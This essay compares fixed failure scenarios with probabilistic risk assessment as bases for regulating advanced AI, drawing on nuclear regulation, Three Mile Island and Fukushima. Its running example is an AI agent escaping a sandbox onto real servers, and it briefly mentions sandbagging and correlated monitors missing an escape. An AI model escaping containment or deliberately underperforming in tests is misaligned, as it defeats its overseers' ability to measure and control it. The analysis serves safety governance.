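# Fixed reference failure scenarios and probabilistic risk models as a basis for AI safety obligations

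## Two ways to decide what a developer must do

Governments that regulate advanced AI must decide what a developer has to test for and prepare for when it builds or releases a powerful model. Regulators of older dangerous industries use two methods. The first is to describe a particular failure in advance and require every company to show that it can withstand or contain that failure. This is called a reference failure scenario, or a design-basis accident in nuclear regulation. The second is to require a risk model, a causal account of how harm might arise with estimates of its likelihood and severity. The regulator can then forbid the activity or demand more safeguards if the estimated risk is too high.

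Take one failure and treat it both ways. A company is testing an AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and take many steps on its own. The test measures how well the agent breaks into computers, and it takes place in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment stocked with practice targets. The agent finds a gap in the seal and starts working on somebody else's real servers. (Developers reported failures of this kind in 2026.)

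Under a fixed-scenario rule, the regulator assumes that the agent has escaped, regardless of how likely that is. The developer has to show, perhaps in a drill, that its staff would notice within, say, ten minutes, and that they would cut the connection, cancel every password the agent has obtained and warn the owner of the servers. Under a probabilistic rule, the developer has to estimate how often an agent would escape in a year of testing, how often it would then reach something important, and how much damage would follow.

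These rules encourage companies to spend on different safeguards. A company with a strong sandbox but no overnight network monitoring could satisfy the probabilistic rule and fail the drill, because the drill starts after the sandbox has failed, so the sandbox's quality doesn't affect the result. If the sandbox were weak and the overnight monitoring excellent, the company could pass the drill and fail the probabilistic rule.

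### Three questions that define risk

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) bases its definition of risk on three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Safety engineers still rely on this definition.

An answer to "what can go wrong" is a scenario: the agent finds an unfiltered connection, steals a password and deletes a customer database. Call it *s*. Its likelihood is *p*, and its severity, the amount of damage it does, is *x*. Each line of the analyst's list is then a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), and the risk is the whole list:

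*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

A hazard is a source of danger, such as an AI agent that can break into computers. Risk also depends on the safeguards against that danger. Kaplan and Garrick use the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it but a great risk to someone in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on an ocean liner. They write risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

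Kaplan and Garrick think it is misleading to define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, as many people do. Suppose that an agent has a 1-in-10 chance per year of causing a $10,000 nuisance and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 million breach. Both products are $1,000 a year, yet hardly anyone would prepare for the two events in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more. If the two events never happen together, the curve shows a 10.01% chance per year of at least $10,000 in damage and a 0.01% chance of at least $10 million, so the rare breach remains visible.

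Standards define risk differently, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The difference matters because what serves a company's objectives may not keep other people safe.

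### With probabilities and without

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, traditionally asked only what can go wrong and what the consequences would be. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, the agency now also asks how likely an accident is. Kaplan and Garrick describe risk as a list of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability (*p*) and the resulting damage. They call the list without the probabilities the hazard, and a regulator who doesn't use probabilities is working from that shorter list.

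This kind of analysis is deterministic, meaning that it assumes the failure happens and examines whether the system can handle it. The NRC's glossary entry *Deterministic (probabilistic)* describes judging a plant by "a predetermined bounding subset of accident sequences", where "bounding" means severe enough to stand in for milder cases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts then also assume the worst starting conditions, a slow operator and a further equipment failure at the wrong moment. The system passes or fails depending on whether it meets the acceptance criterion, a measurable limit that must hold throughout the scenario, such as a maximum fuel temperature in a reactor or the ten minutes in the escape drill.

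Such a rule still depends partly on likelihood. Touzet and colleagues describe the nuclear scenarios as a limited number of *credible* accidents. The regulator decides which accidents are credible when it draws up the list, usually without assigning a probability.

In nuclear power, probabilistic analysis takes the form of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts list as many accident sequences as they can, sometimes thousands, and estimate the frequency and consequences of each. They aim for realistic estimates rather than the pessimistic assumptions used in deterministic analysis. The result is a profile of the risk. To decide what to allow, the regulator also needs a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk above which the activity must stop or have more safeguards.

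No major jurisdiction has publicly chosen an acceptable failure rate for AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically. Aviation has a figure of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), which experts reached by consensus. Many uses of AI have neither an accident record from which to derive a figure nor an existing public agreement to write down.

Kaplan and Garrick would have doubted that a single figure could settle whether a risk is acceptable. On their view, a risk is acceptable only as part of the best available package of costs, benefits and risks. A small risk is unacceptable if a company could remove it cheaply, and a much larger one may be acceptable if it brings a large benefit. This is a difficulty for any fixed threshold, though a regulator might answer that it needs a threshold it can enforce, and that it can weigh costs and benefits when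 setting one. An acceptance criterion such as ten minutes is open to the same complaint, because somebody chose that number too.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can carry out the steps of a cyber attack. The term is not specific to either method. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at such tests, and they object that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. A high score on a hacking test shows that the agent could attack a server. A risk model must also estimate how often the agent would get the chance, which servers it would find and what the owner would lose.

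A preparedness requirement obliges a developer to have plans, staff, equipment and exercises ready for a failure that prevention did not stop. In the example, it would cover the people on call, the switch that cuts the agent off, and an up-to-date way to contact the servers' owner. A regulator can derive these requirements from a fixed scenario or from the worst entries in a risk model.

### Chance and ignorance

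An estimate of how often the agent escapes its sandbox mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The first is inherent randomness, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates it with coins and dice, because more study will not help anyone predict a fair toss. AI agents have something like it because they usually choose their outputs partly at random, so the same agent may escape in one run of a task and not in the next. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the sandbox may have a hole that no one has found, or the agent may behave differently when the task looks real.

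The line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is partly a matter of convenience. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability. Frequency is how often something would happen over many repetitions, while probability is a degree of confidence. For example, being 63.2% sure of something means being as sure of it as of drawing a number no higher than 632 from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. An analyst who does not know a scenario's frequency should therefore report a probability distribution over possible frequencies. This replaces the single risk curve with a family of curves, which lets the analyst say, for instance, that they are 90% confident that damage of a given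 size happens no more often than a given rate.

If an agent makes 1,000 independent attempts at a task and never escapes its sandbox, the 95% upper confidence limit on its escape rate is about 0.3% per attempt. Another 9,000 attempts without an escape would lower the limit to about 0.03%. But both figures apply only to that agent, that sandbox and that kind of task. More repetitions would not show whether the next sandbox is as secure, and Touzet and colleagues regard this kind of lack of knowledge as the larger part of the problem with advanced AI. There is little historical data, and developers fit their models to data instead of designing them part by part, so they have no design to reason from.

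Deterministic analysts face the same ignorance, so they leave a safety margin by making the pessimistic assumptions described above. They must again judge whether the margin is wide enough, which is hard for a system that nobody fully understands.

### Who does the work

Arguments about these methods often confuse the choice of whether to use probabilities with the choice of who does the work, the regulator or the company. All four combinations exist, although people tend to picture the regulator writing fixed scenarios and the company building risk models. Touzet and colleagues describe both banking examples below, and the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* describes both nuclear ones.

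| | Regulator does the work | Company does the work |
|---|---|---|
| **No probabilities** | Financial supervisors set a severe recession or market fall and assess whether banks would withstand it | Banks run their own deterministic tests on systems that must not fail, such as core payments |
| **Probabilities** | The NRC calculates how close an event at a reactor came to damaging the core, as a conditional probability | Reactor owners model their own plants to find weak points |

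In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every reactor owner to search its plant for "vulnerabilities" to severe accidents, and let each owner define the term. All of them used probabilistic risk assessment. Some counted a type of accident sequence as a vulnerability if it was expected to damage the core more than once in 10,000 years, or if it made up more than half of the plant's total core damage frequency. An owner who chooses the cut-off can strongly influence how many vulnerabilities the search finds.

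That problem arises because developers assess themselves. A company could also write itself an easy escape drill, whereas a risk model built by the regulator would not raise the problem in the same form. People who object that AI developers will produce flattering numbers may therefore be objecting to self-assessment rather than to the use of numbers.

The work includes writing the scenarios, running the analysis, auditing it and setting the limit, and different parties can do each part. Touzet and colleagues outline one way to divide it for AI, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with thresholds set in advance. A fixed-scenario regime can also divide the work, with the regulator writing the scenario and the company running the drill.

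### Six grounds for comparison

The first point of comparison is coverage, or how much of what can go wrong a method catches. Kaplan and Garrick report a standing criticism of reactor risk studies, that the worrying accidents are the ones missing from the list. Their remedy is to add a category called "other" and assign it a probability like any other category, using as evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. This includes unlisted accidents in the risk estimate, but gives an engineer nothing specific to design against. A regulator's short list of scenarios also leaves out possible accidents, and has no category to account for them. Touzet and colleagues think this gap is especially wide for general-purpose AI, where they consider it unworkable at present to name a complete and stable set of accidents and prove that a system survives them. They also concede that people who build risk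 models find it very difficult to foresee every path to harm.

The two approaches can also be judged by whether an outsider can check the result. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding. According to Touzet and colleagues, it accepts only evidence from observation, measurement or test that someone can verify, and it excludes probability estimates from certification because no one can verify them. Engineers still use such estimates for new technology with no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries on board. Nearly all AI is new in this way, so it is unclear whether AI safety obligations should exclude probability estimates, as SUBSAFE certification does, or allow them, as the Navy does for new technology.

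Developers can also game either method, by preparing for the fixed scenario and neglecting similar ones, or by choosing convenient assumptions when they build their own risk model. An AI model that deliberately underperforms in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, would make the evidence unreliable for both methods.

A regulator also has to compare companies, and it can do so directly if every developer runs the same escape drill. Risk estimates are harder to compare. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational analysts with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk, but rival companies do not have identical evidence. Their risk curves may also cross, with one company more prone to small incidents and another to large ones. In that case, neither risk is greater until someone decides how to weigh small incidents against large ones.

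The cost of either approach includes the analysis itself and any money spent on the wrong protections. A PRA with thousands of sequences needs specialists and data. A fixed scenario is cheaper to analyse, but it can force every company to pay for protection that few of them need. According to the NRC, risk information can show where deterministic rules are too cautious and where they are not cautious enough.

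The last ground is how quickly each approach can be updated, and older industries offer the least guidance on this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that they repeatedly cite the pace of AI progress and the difficulty of monitoring software as limits on what carries over. A reactor design stays much the same for decades, but an AI agent that cannot leave its sandbox may have a successor within months that can. The regulator would then need a new scenario, or the developer a new risk estimate.

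## How a fixed reference accident sets requirements in nuclear power

The United States opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, before any commercial reactor had run long enough to provide a record of accidents. Without that record, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated the industry, could not work out how often a reactor would fail, but it could estimate the consequences of a failure.

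### The maximum credible accident

The AEC's first safeguard was distance. In 1950 its advisers proposed a rule of thumb for the radius of the empty zone around a reactor:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

Here *R* is in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat would need a radius of one mile. A modern plant producing 3 million would need a radius of about 17 miles, enclosing more than 900 square miles with nobody living there. Companies wanted to build closer to the towns that would buy the electricity, so they offered to replace some of the distance with a containment, a strong and nearly airtight building around the reactor.

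The AEC needed an accident to design against when deciding how strong the containment building should be. A 1957 study for the AEC considered the most extreme accident, in which half the core escaped into the open air while the wind blew towards a city, and estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. This scenario assumed there was no containment, so it could not be used to set the building's strength. Regulators instead picked the worst accident they thought could realistically happen, the "maximum credible accident", and asked designers to show that the public would be safe even then. For water-cooled reactors, they chose the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe.

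Regulators used the word "credible" in place of a probability that nobody could calculate. Industry engineers argued that even this accident was not credible, because reactor pipes were too ductile to snap. AEC staff were just as confident that meltdowns were unlikely. In 1971 they estimated the odds of major core damage at one in 100 million per reactor per year, which a later NRC report called optimistic by several orders of magnitude. So regulators who leave probabilities out of their rules can still be badly wrong about likelihood, and the mistake is harder to spot because the rule contains no number to check.

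By then the AEC no longer believed that containment alone was enough. Its research between 1958 and 1964 indicated that a molten core could melt through its steel vessel and then erode the concrete floor below. Safety now depended on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. The term "design-basis accident" gradually replaced the old one, and the list grew to more than a dozen accidents, including power surges and the loss of the water supply to the boilers. The newer term identifies only the accidents that engineers must design for, and leaves open whether something worse could happen.

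In tests on a small model reactor around 1970, the emergency cooling water ran straight back out through the broken pipe. Opponents of nuclear power used the results to contest licences. The US Atomic Energy Commission held long public hearings in 1972 and issued binding limits in January 1974. The largest pipe break has been the most demanding reference accident ever since.

### The large pipe break, step by step

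A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. At first this decay heat is 6 or 7% of full power, or around 200 megawatts in a plant that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. Fuel that is not under water can heat itself past its melting point.

The plant's owner must analyse the following accident, told here for a common type of reactor that keeps its cooling water under high pressure:

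1. The largest pipe in the cooling system breaks clean through, and water pours out of both ends. Much of it flashes into steam, and the reactor vessel empties in less than a minute.
2. The plant loses its connection to the electricity grid, so the emergency pumps can run only on the plant's own diesel generators.
3. The single safety component whose loss would do most harm also fails. This is often one of the diesel generators, because every pump that depends on it stops too.
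4. Tanks under gas pressure push the first emergency water into the vessel without any pumps. The surviving pumps must then refill the vessel and cover the fuel.
5. The pumps collect the spilled water from the bottom of the containment and send it round again, for as long as the fuel needs cooling.

The third step applies the single-failure rule, which requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. Owners do not have to assume a second, independent component failure.

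The plant passes if it stays within five limits. They appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, better known as 10 CFR 50.46:

- The cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, must not get hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C).
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
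- The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- The core must then stay at an acceptably low temperature for as long as its long-lived radioactivity requires.

The first three limits concern the reaction between steam and hot cladding, which is mostly zirconium. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle, so the cladding tubes may shatter when cold water reaches them. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) describes the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for what regulators cared about, which was whether water could still cool the core. An inspector can compare a calculated temperature with 2,200°F far more easily than judge whether a heap of damaged fuel would be coolable.

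These limits were in force in July 2026, and the section was last amended in August 2007. The owner of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, for example, calculated a peak temperature of 2,110°F for its worst case, 90°F below the limit.

### What the plant needs as a result

Each assumption in the scenario obliges the owner to provide something.

| What the owner must assume | What the plant needs |
|---|---|
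| The largest pipe breaks and empties the vessel | Pressurised water tanks, and pumps large enough to refill the vessel quickly |
| The grid connection fails | Diesel generators on site that start within seconds |
| The worst single component fails | At least two separate sets of pumps, generators and controls |
| The escaping water turns to steam | A containment that can take the pressure |
| The fuel releases radioactive material into the containment | Tight limits on leaks, and enough distance from the public |

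Owners must also buy and maintain this equipment to a higher standard. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a large package of rule changes that the agency proposed in July 2026, the design-basis events determine which parts of a plant count as "safety-related" and so need stricter quality assurance. A part that plays no role in surviving a listed accident may not need this stricter quality assurance.

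The last row of the table contradicts the first three by design. The first three describe emergency cooling that works well enough to keep the core in one piece, while the siting analysis assumes that the fuel releases a substantial amount of radioactive material, as if the cooling had failed. Regulators test each layer of protection as though the one before it had failed, much like an escape drill that begins after the AI agent has left its sandbox. In the siting analysis, a person standing at the plant's boundary for the worst two hours must receive no more than 25 rem, well below the dose that causes radiation sickness.

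The large break also constrains ordinary operation. According to the NRC, it affects the number of pressurised tanks, how quickly the diesels must start, the speed of the valves, the settings of the containment's water sprays and the power at which the reactor may run. The agency's July 2026 proposal would let owners analyse the largest breaks under milder assumptions because they are much rarer than small ones. It expects some of the resulting changes to improve safety, because owners could adjust their equipment to handle smaller, likelier leaks better. Preparing for the large break may therefore have made plants slightly worse at handling more common accidents. For example, a diesel that must reach full speed from cold in about ten seconds wears faster than one with a minute to warm up.

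### Why the method needs no probability

The NRC says the conditions in some of these analyses "generally do not represent actual accident sequences". It calls them conservative surrogates, meaning they are deliberately harsher than a real accident is likely to be. Under the traditional calculation method, an owner assumes the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, then adds 20% to the standard figure for decay heat. Together, these assumptions raise the assumed decay heat by about 22% (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224), before the owner accounts for the lost grid connection or the failed component.

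The margin may also protect the plant in accidents that nobody listed. Suppose that every accident *a* makes several demands on the plant: *d*₁(*a*) is the flow of water it needs, *d*₂(*a*) the pressure inside the containment, *d*₃(*a*) the number of hours without grid power, and so on. A plant that can handle the reference accident *r* can also handle any accident for which

*d*ᵢ(*a*) ≤ *d*ᵢ(*r*), for every *i*

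This holds however likely *a* is, and whether or not anyone has thought of it, but only if *a* is no worse than the reference accident on any demand. The argument doesn't cover an accident that needs much less water than the large break but lasts longer or confuses the operators.

The largest break may not be the most severe, even for a single requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires owners to calculate breaks of many sizes and in many places, enough to ensure that they include the most severe. In Palo Verde's calculations, a break slightly smaller than the full rupture came closest to the oxidation limit.

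Outsiders can also check the result. The owner submits a calculated temperature, and the regulator compares it with the limit and examines the model behind it. If the owner finds an error that moves the peak temperature by more than 50°F, it must report the error within 30 days under the Code of Federal Regulations and propose a schedule for redoing the analysis or otherwise showing that the plant complies. Since 1988, the NRC has accepted realistic models in place of the pessimistic one. An owner who uses a realistic model must show a high probability that the limits would hold, given the uncertainty in the model, but no owner has to estimate the probability that the pipe breaks.

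Regulators find fixed limits hard to revise. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits after research had found further ways for hot cladding to become brittle. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, McCree (2016), the agency's executive director, asked the commissioners to approve a final version. In 2022 a petitioner, Ralph Meyer, asked the NRC to abolish the temperature and oxidation limits, but both were still in the rule in July 2026. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005) had already put forward an option similar to the 2026 proposal for milder treatment of the largest breaks. The agency's chairman told reporters that the commissioners would review a final version of the 2026 package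 around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

The list of accidents is also tied to one technology. The NRC wrote its standard list for large water-cooled reactors and concedes that it has limited applicability to other designs. Slow revision and dependence on one technology would both cause more trouble with AI agents, because developers replace them so quickly.

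### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the boilers stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure but then stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to drain through it. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

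Emergency pumps started automatically within minutes. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the system's pressure steady, and it was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak. About half the core melted.

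The leak was tiny compared with the large pipe break used as the reference accident, and the emergency pumps could have coped with it if the operators had left them running. But it was harder to understand than the reference accident, and nobody had measured that difficulty. A large break is over so quickly that only automatic equipment can respond, so engineers who studied it learned little about what operators would do. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, criticised the industry and the NRC for concentrating on large breaks and neglecting slower accidents that depend on human decisions.

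The Kemeny commission also found that the list of safety-related equipment omitted both the relief valve and the second valve on the same line. The relief valve was left off because the second valve could close the line, and the second valve was left off because the relief valve was in front of it.

In its 2026 proposal, the NRC states that leaks from stuck-open valves and failed seals are more frequent than leaks from broken pipes. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full probabilistic assessment of American reactors, had already pointed to small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. In 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, and the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.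 A published study and a near miss had therefore provided better information about likelihood before the Three Mile Island accident, but the regulator had not turned it into requirements.

Defenders of design-basis accidents can point to what happened next. The damaged cladding produced far more hydrogen than the 1% limit allows, and about ten hours into the accident the hydrogen burned inside the containment. The pressure jumped to about 28 pounds per square inch, but the building held. Engineers had designed it for 60, mainly to withstand the steam that a large pipe break would release. The NRC later estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, less than that from a chest X-ray. A margin that came from one accident therefore limited the harm from a quite different one, which supports the argument about unlisted accidents.

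Afterwards the NRC required better training for operators, a direct indication of whether relief valves are open, and plans for evacuating the surrounding area. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators no longer had to identify the accident before they could follow the right instructions. Operators now use measurements such as falling pressure or rising temperature to decide how to keep the core cool, whatever the cause.

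### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. As designed, the three running reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, less than an hour before the tsunami arrived.

According to the Japanese government's June 2011 report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the original licence for the Fukushima Daiichi plant assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In 2002 the plant's owner, TEPCO, raised its estimate to 5.7 metres and moved some pump equipment higher. The tsunami in 2011 reached 14 to 15 metres.

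The water disabled all but one of the plant's 13 diesel generators and much of the switchgear that distributed their power. Three cores melted over the following days without a large pipe breaking, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

A single-failure rule gives little protection against this kind of event. Suppose each of two generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and a regulator might reasonably ignore the possibility. But if both generators stand in basements that the same wave can flood, their failures are not independent, and the second generator adds almost no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In their 1990 design guide, Japanese regulators also told designers that they need not consider a long loss of all AC power, because the lines or the generators would be repaired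 in time.

One reading of this failure is that the method was sound but the number was wrong. TEPCO's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, and a regulator who insisted on that figure would have forced the company to build higher walls or move the generators. Another reading is that any fixed height has the same weakness, because showing that a plant can withstand 5.7 metres does not show what happens above that height. The plant might lose its protection gradually as the water rises, or lose nearly all of it at once when the water reaches the generators, a pattern engineers call a cliff edge. The two readings are compatible, but the second matters more for a regulator with little data, who has to expect that some of the chosen numbers will be wrong.

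Fukushima also weakens the defence based on Three Mile Island. Fukushima's older reactors had a much smaller type of containment. Designers could make it small because a pool of water would condense the steam from a broken pipe, which was the reference accident. But hydrogen does not condense, and the small building had little room to hold it. Both types of containment satisfied the regulators' pipe-break analysis, though only the large one had enough spare capacity for an accident outside that analysis. Such spare capacity is unintended, and engineers will tend to remove it as they find cheaper ways to meet the reference scenario.

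### The US rule on beyond-design-basis events

The NRC had already required American plant owners to prepare for two more events, a temporary loss of all AC power and a reactor that fails to shut down when it should. It imposed both requirements after experience at working plants had revealed the risk. It did not add either event to the formal list of design-basis accidents, so owners could meet the requirements with ordinary equipment and less pessimistic analysis.

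In March 2012, a year after Fukushima, the NRC issued emergency orders to American plants (Southeast Compact Commission, *NRC to Issue Final Rule for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors*, 2019). The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) then made the main orders a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* requires owners to assume that a natural disaster has cut off all AC power and the normal route for getting rid of heat, such as the pipes to a river or the sea. They do not have to specify how big the flood or earthquake was. They must have a plan to keep the cores, containments and pools of used fuel cool across the whole site at once, with outside help for as long as necessary. The rule also covers explosions or fires that destroy large areas of a plant. American owners keep portable pumps and generators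 at their plants for these purposes and share two national depots of spare equipment.

This is still a fixed scenario, and owners don't have to estimate how likely it is. But it covers many accidents that a list of causes would miss. A tsunami, a burst dam and an ice storm could all leave a plant without power, and the same portable generator would help after any of them. Similarly, under the emergency procedures that followed Three Mile Island, operators no longer had to identify the accident before responding.

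A failure like the one at Fukushima could still happen under this rule. The Code of Federal Regulations requires owners to protect the portable equipment only against natural events as severe as those in the plant's original design basis. If the original design assumed too small a flood, a flood that disables the installed generators could also reach the spare ones stored on site. The plant would then need equipment from the national depots to arrive in time.

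NRC staff had drafted a stricter rule that required drills and made owners deal with newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards. The commissioners removed both requirements and some of the training provisions, according to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*. They then approved the rule by three votes to two in January 2019, as Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reported. The rule still requires training, and the agency's guidance still treats drills as part of one acceptable way to comply. But the text of the rule does not require drills, even though the rule relies on people to find, move and connect the portable equipment in the hours after a disaster.

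## How probabilistic risk assessment produces a number, and how far to trust it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) treats a rare accident as a combination of small failures and calculates its frequency from theirs. Too few reactor cores have melted for engineers to measure how often meltdowns happen, but engineers know roughly how often pumps fail to start, valves stick and power lines go down, because plants keep records of these failures.

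### From failed parts to an accident frequency

Analysts draw two kinds of diagram. One, the event tree, runs forward in time from an initiating event, such as a leak or a power cut. It forks at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, which ends with either a safe plant or a damaged one. Ten safeguards would give 1,024 paths, but analysts can drop many of them. If a plant has no electricity, for instance, it doesn't matter whether its electric pumps work.

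A fault tree starts with a failure, such as "no emergency water reaches the core", and the analyst traces its possible causes back to parts with failure records. If several causes must all occur to produce the failure, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and, provided they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and, when the probabilities are small, can add them.

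The fault trees supply the failure probabilities at the forks of the event tree. The frequency of a sequence is then

*f* = *f*₀ × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ

Here *f*₀ is how many times a year the initiating event happens, and each *P* is the probability that a safeguard fails (or works, on a success branch), given everything that has already happened in the sequence. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core.

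Suppose that an invented plant loses its normal cooling once in 1,000 years, or 0.001 times a year. It has two backup pumps, and either one can cool the core alone. The fault tree for each pump has four causes under an OR gate: the motor fails (0.004), the pump has no power (0.003), debris blocks the inlet (0.002), or a technician has left a valve shut after maintenance (0.001). Together they give a failure probability of 0.01, or 1 in 100. The event tree has three paths:

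| Path | Calculation | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A works | 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 | Safe |
| Pump A fails, pump B works | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0000099 | Safe |
| Both pumps fail | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0000001 | Core damage |

The plant damages its core once in 10 million years, if the pumps fail independently. But the same technician may service both pumps on the same afternoon, following the same faulty instructions, and leave both valves shut. In that case 10% of each pump's failures (0.001 out of 0.01) have a cause that disables the other pump too. This is a common-cause failure, like the flood that reached the generators at Fukushima. The probability of losing both pumps is now

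0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

Multiplying this by the 0.001 chance per year of losing normal cooling gives an accident about once in 900,000 years, roughly eleven times as often as before. An analyst who tested each pump separately would still find that it failed 1 time in 100.

The result depends heavily on the shared fraction. If 1% of pump failures had a shared cause, the accident would happen about once in 5 million years, and if 20% did, about once in 480,000 years. Analysts have few records from which to estimate this fraction, because two pumps seldom fail together. Nor would a third pump help much. With independent failures it would make the accident 100 times rarer, but with a 10% shared cause that also disables the third pump, it would lower the frequency by only about 7%. (Two AI monitors built on the same underlying model could miss the same escape for a similar reason.)

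### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC started the first full probabilistic risk assessment in 1972, partly to advise Congress on the law that limits nuclear companies' liability for accidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC safety adviser Stephen Hanauer wondered whether the agency dared attempt it before it knew how, because earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent.

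Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, led the work. His team modelled two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent the roughly 100 large reactors that the United States expected to have. Such a plant has about 20,000 safety components. Where failure records were sparse, the team gave each component a range of failure rates, often extending above and below the central figure by a factor of three to ten.

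The NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory work by the time the team finished. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, estimated that a core melt would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That frequency was 5,000 times higher than the AEC staff's 1971 estimate, so the new method had corrected a very large mistake, even if it had errors of its own.

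Its main finding was that the large pipe break, which had shaped reactor design for years, contributed less to the total than small leaks, human error and "transients". Transients are disturbances such as a sudden loss of the pumps that feed the boilers.

The NRC's publicity emphasized the total instead. Its press release put the chance that a person living near a plant would be fatally injured in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, and said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The study's executive summary made similar comparisons, including one with the risk of being hit by a meteor.

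### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee responsible for nuclear matters, told the NRC that he had misgivings about the study and its summary. In July 1977 the agency appointed seven reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the combination of fault trees and event trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. But they were certain that the study's error bands were too narrow, though they couldn't say by how much.

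They also couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, because they found mistakes in both directions. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrates both kinds of mistake. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around the control cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled equipment all over the plant. An assessment that assumed that this equipment would fail independently would have underestimated the risk. But the operators improvised and kept the core under water, so an assessment that gave them no credit for improvising would have overestimated it. Lewis and colleagues found both faults in the study, which treated common causes of failure inadequately and had no way to quantify human adaptability.

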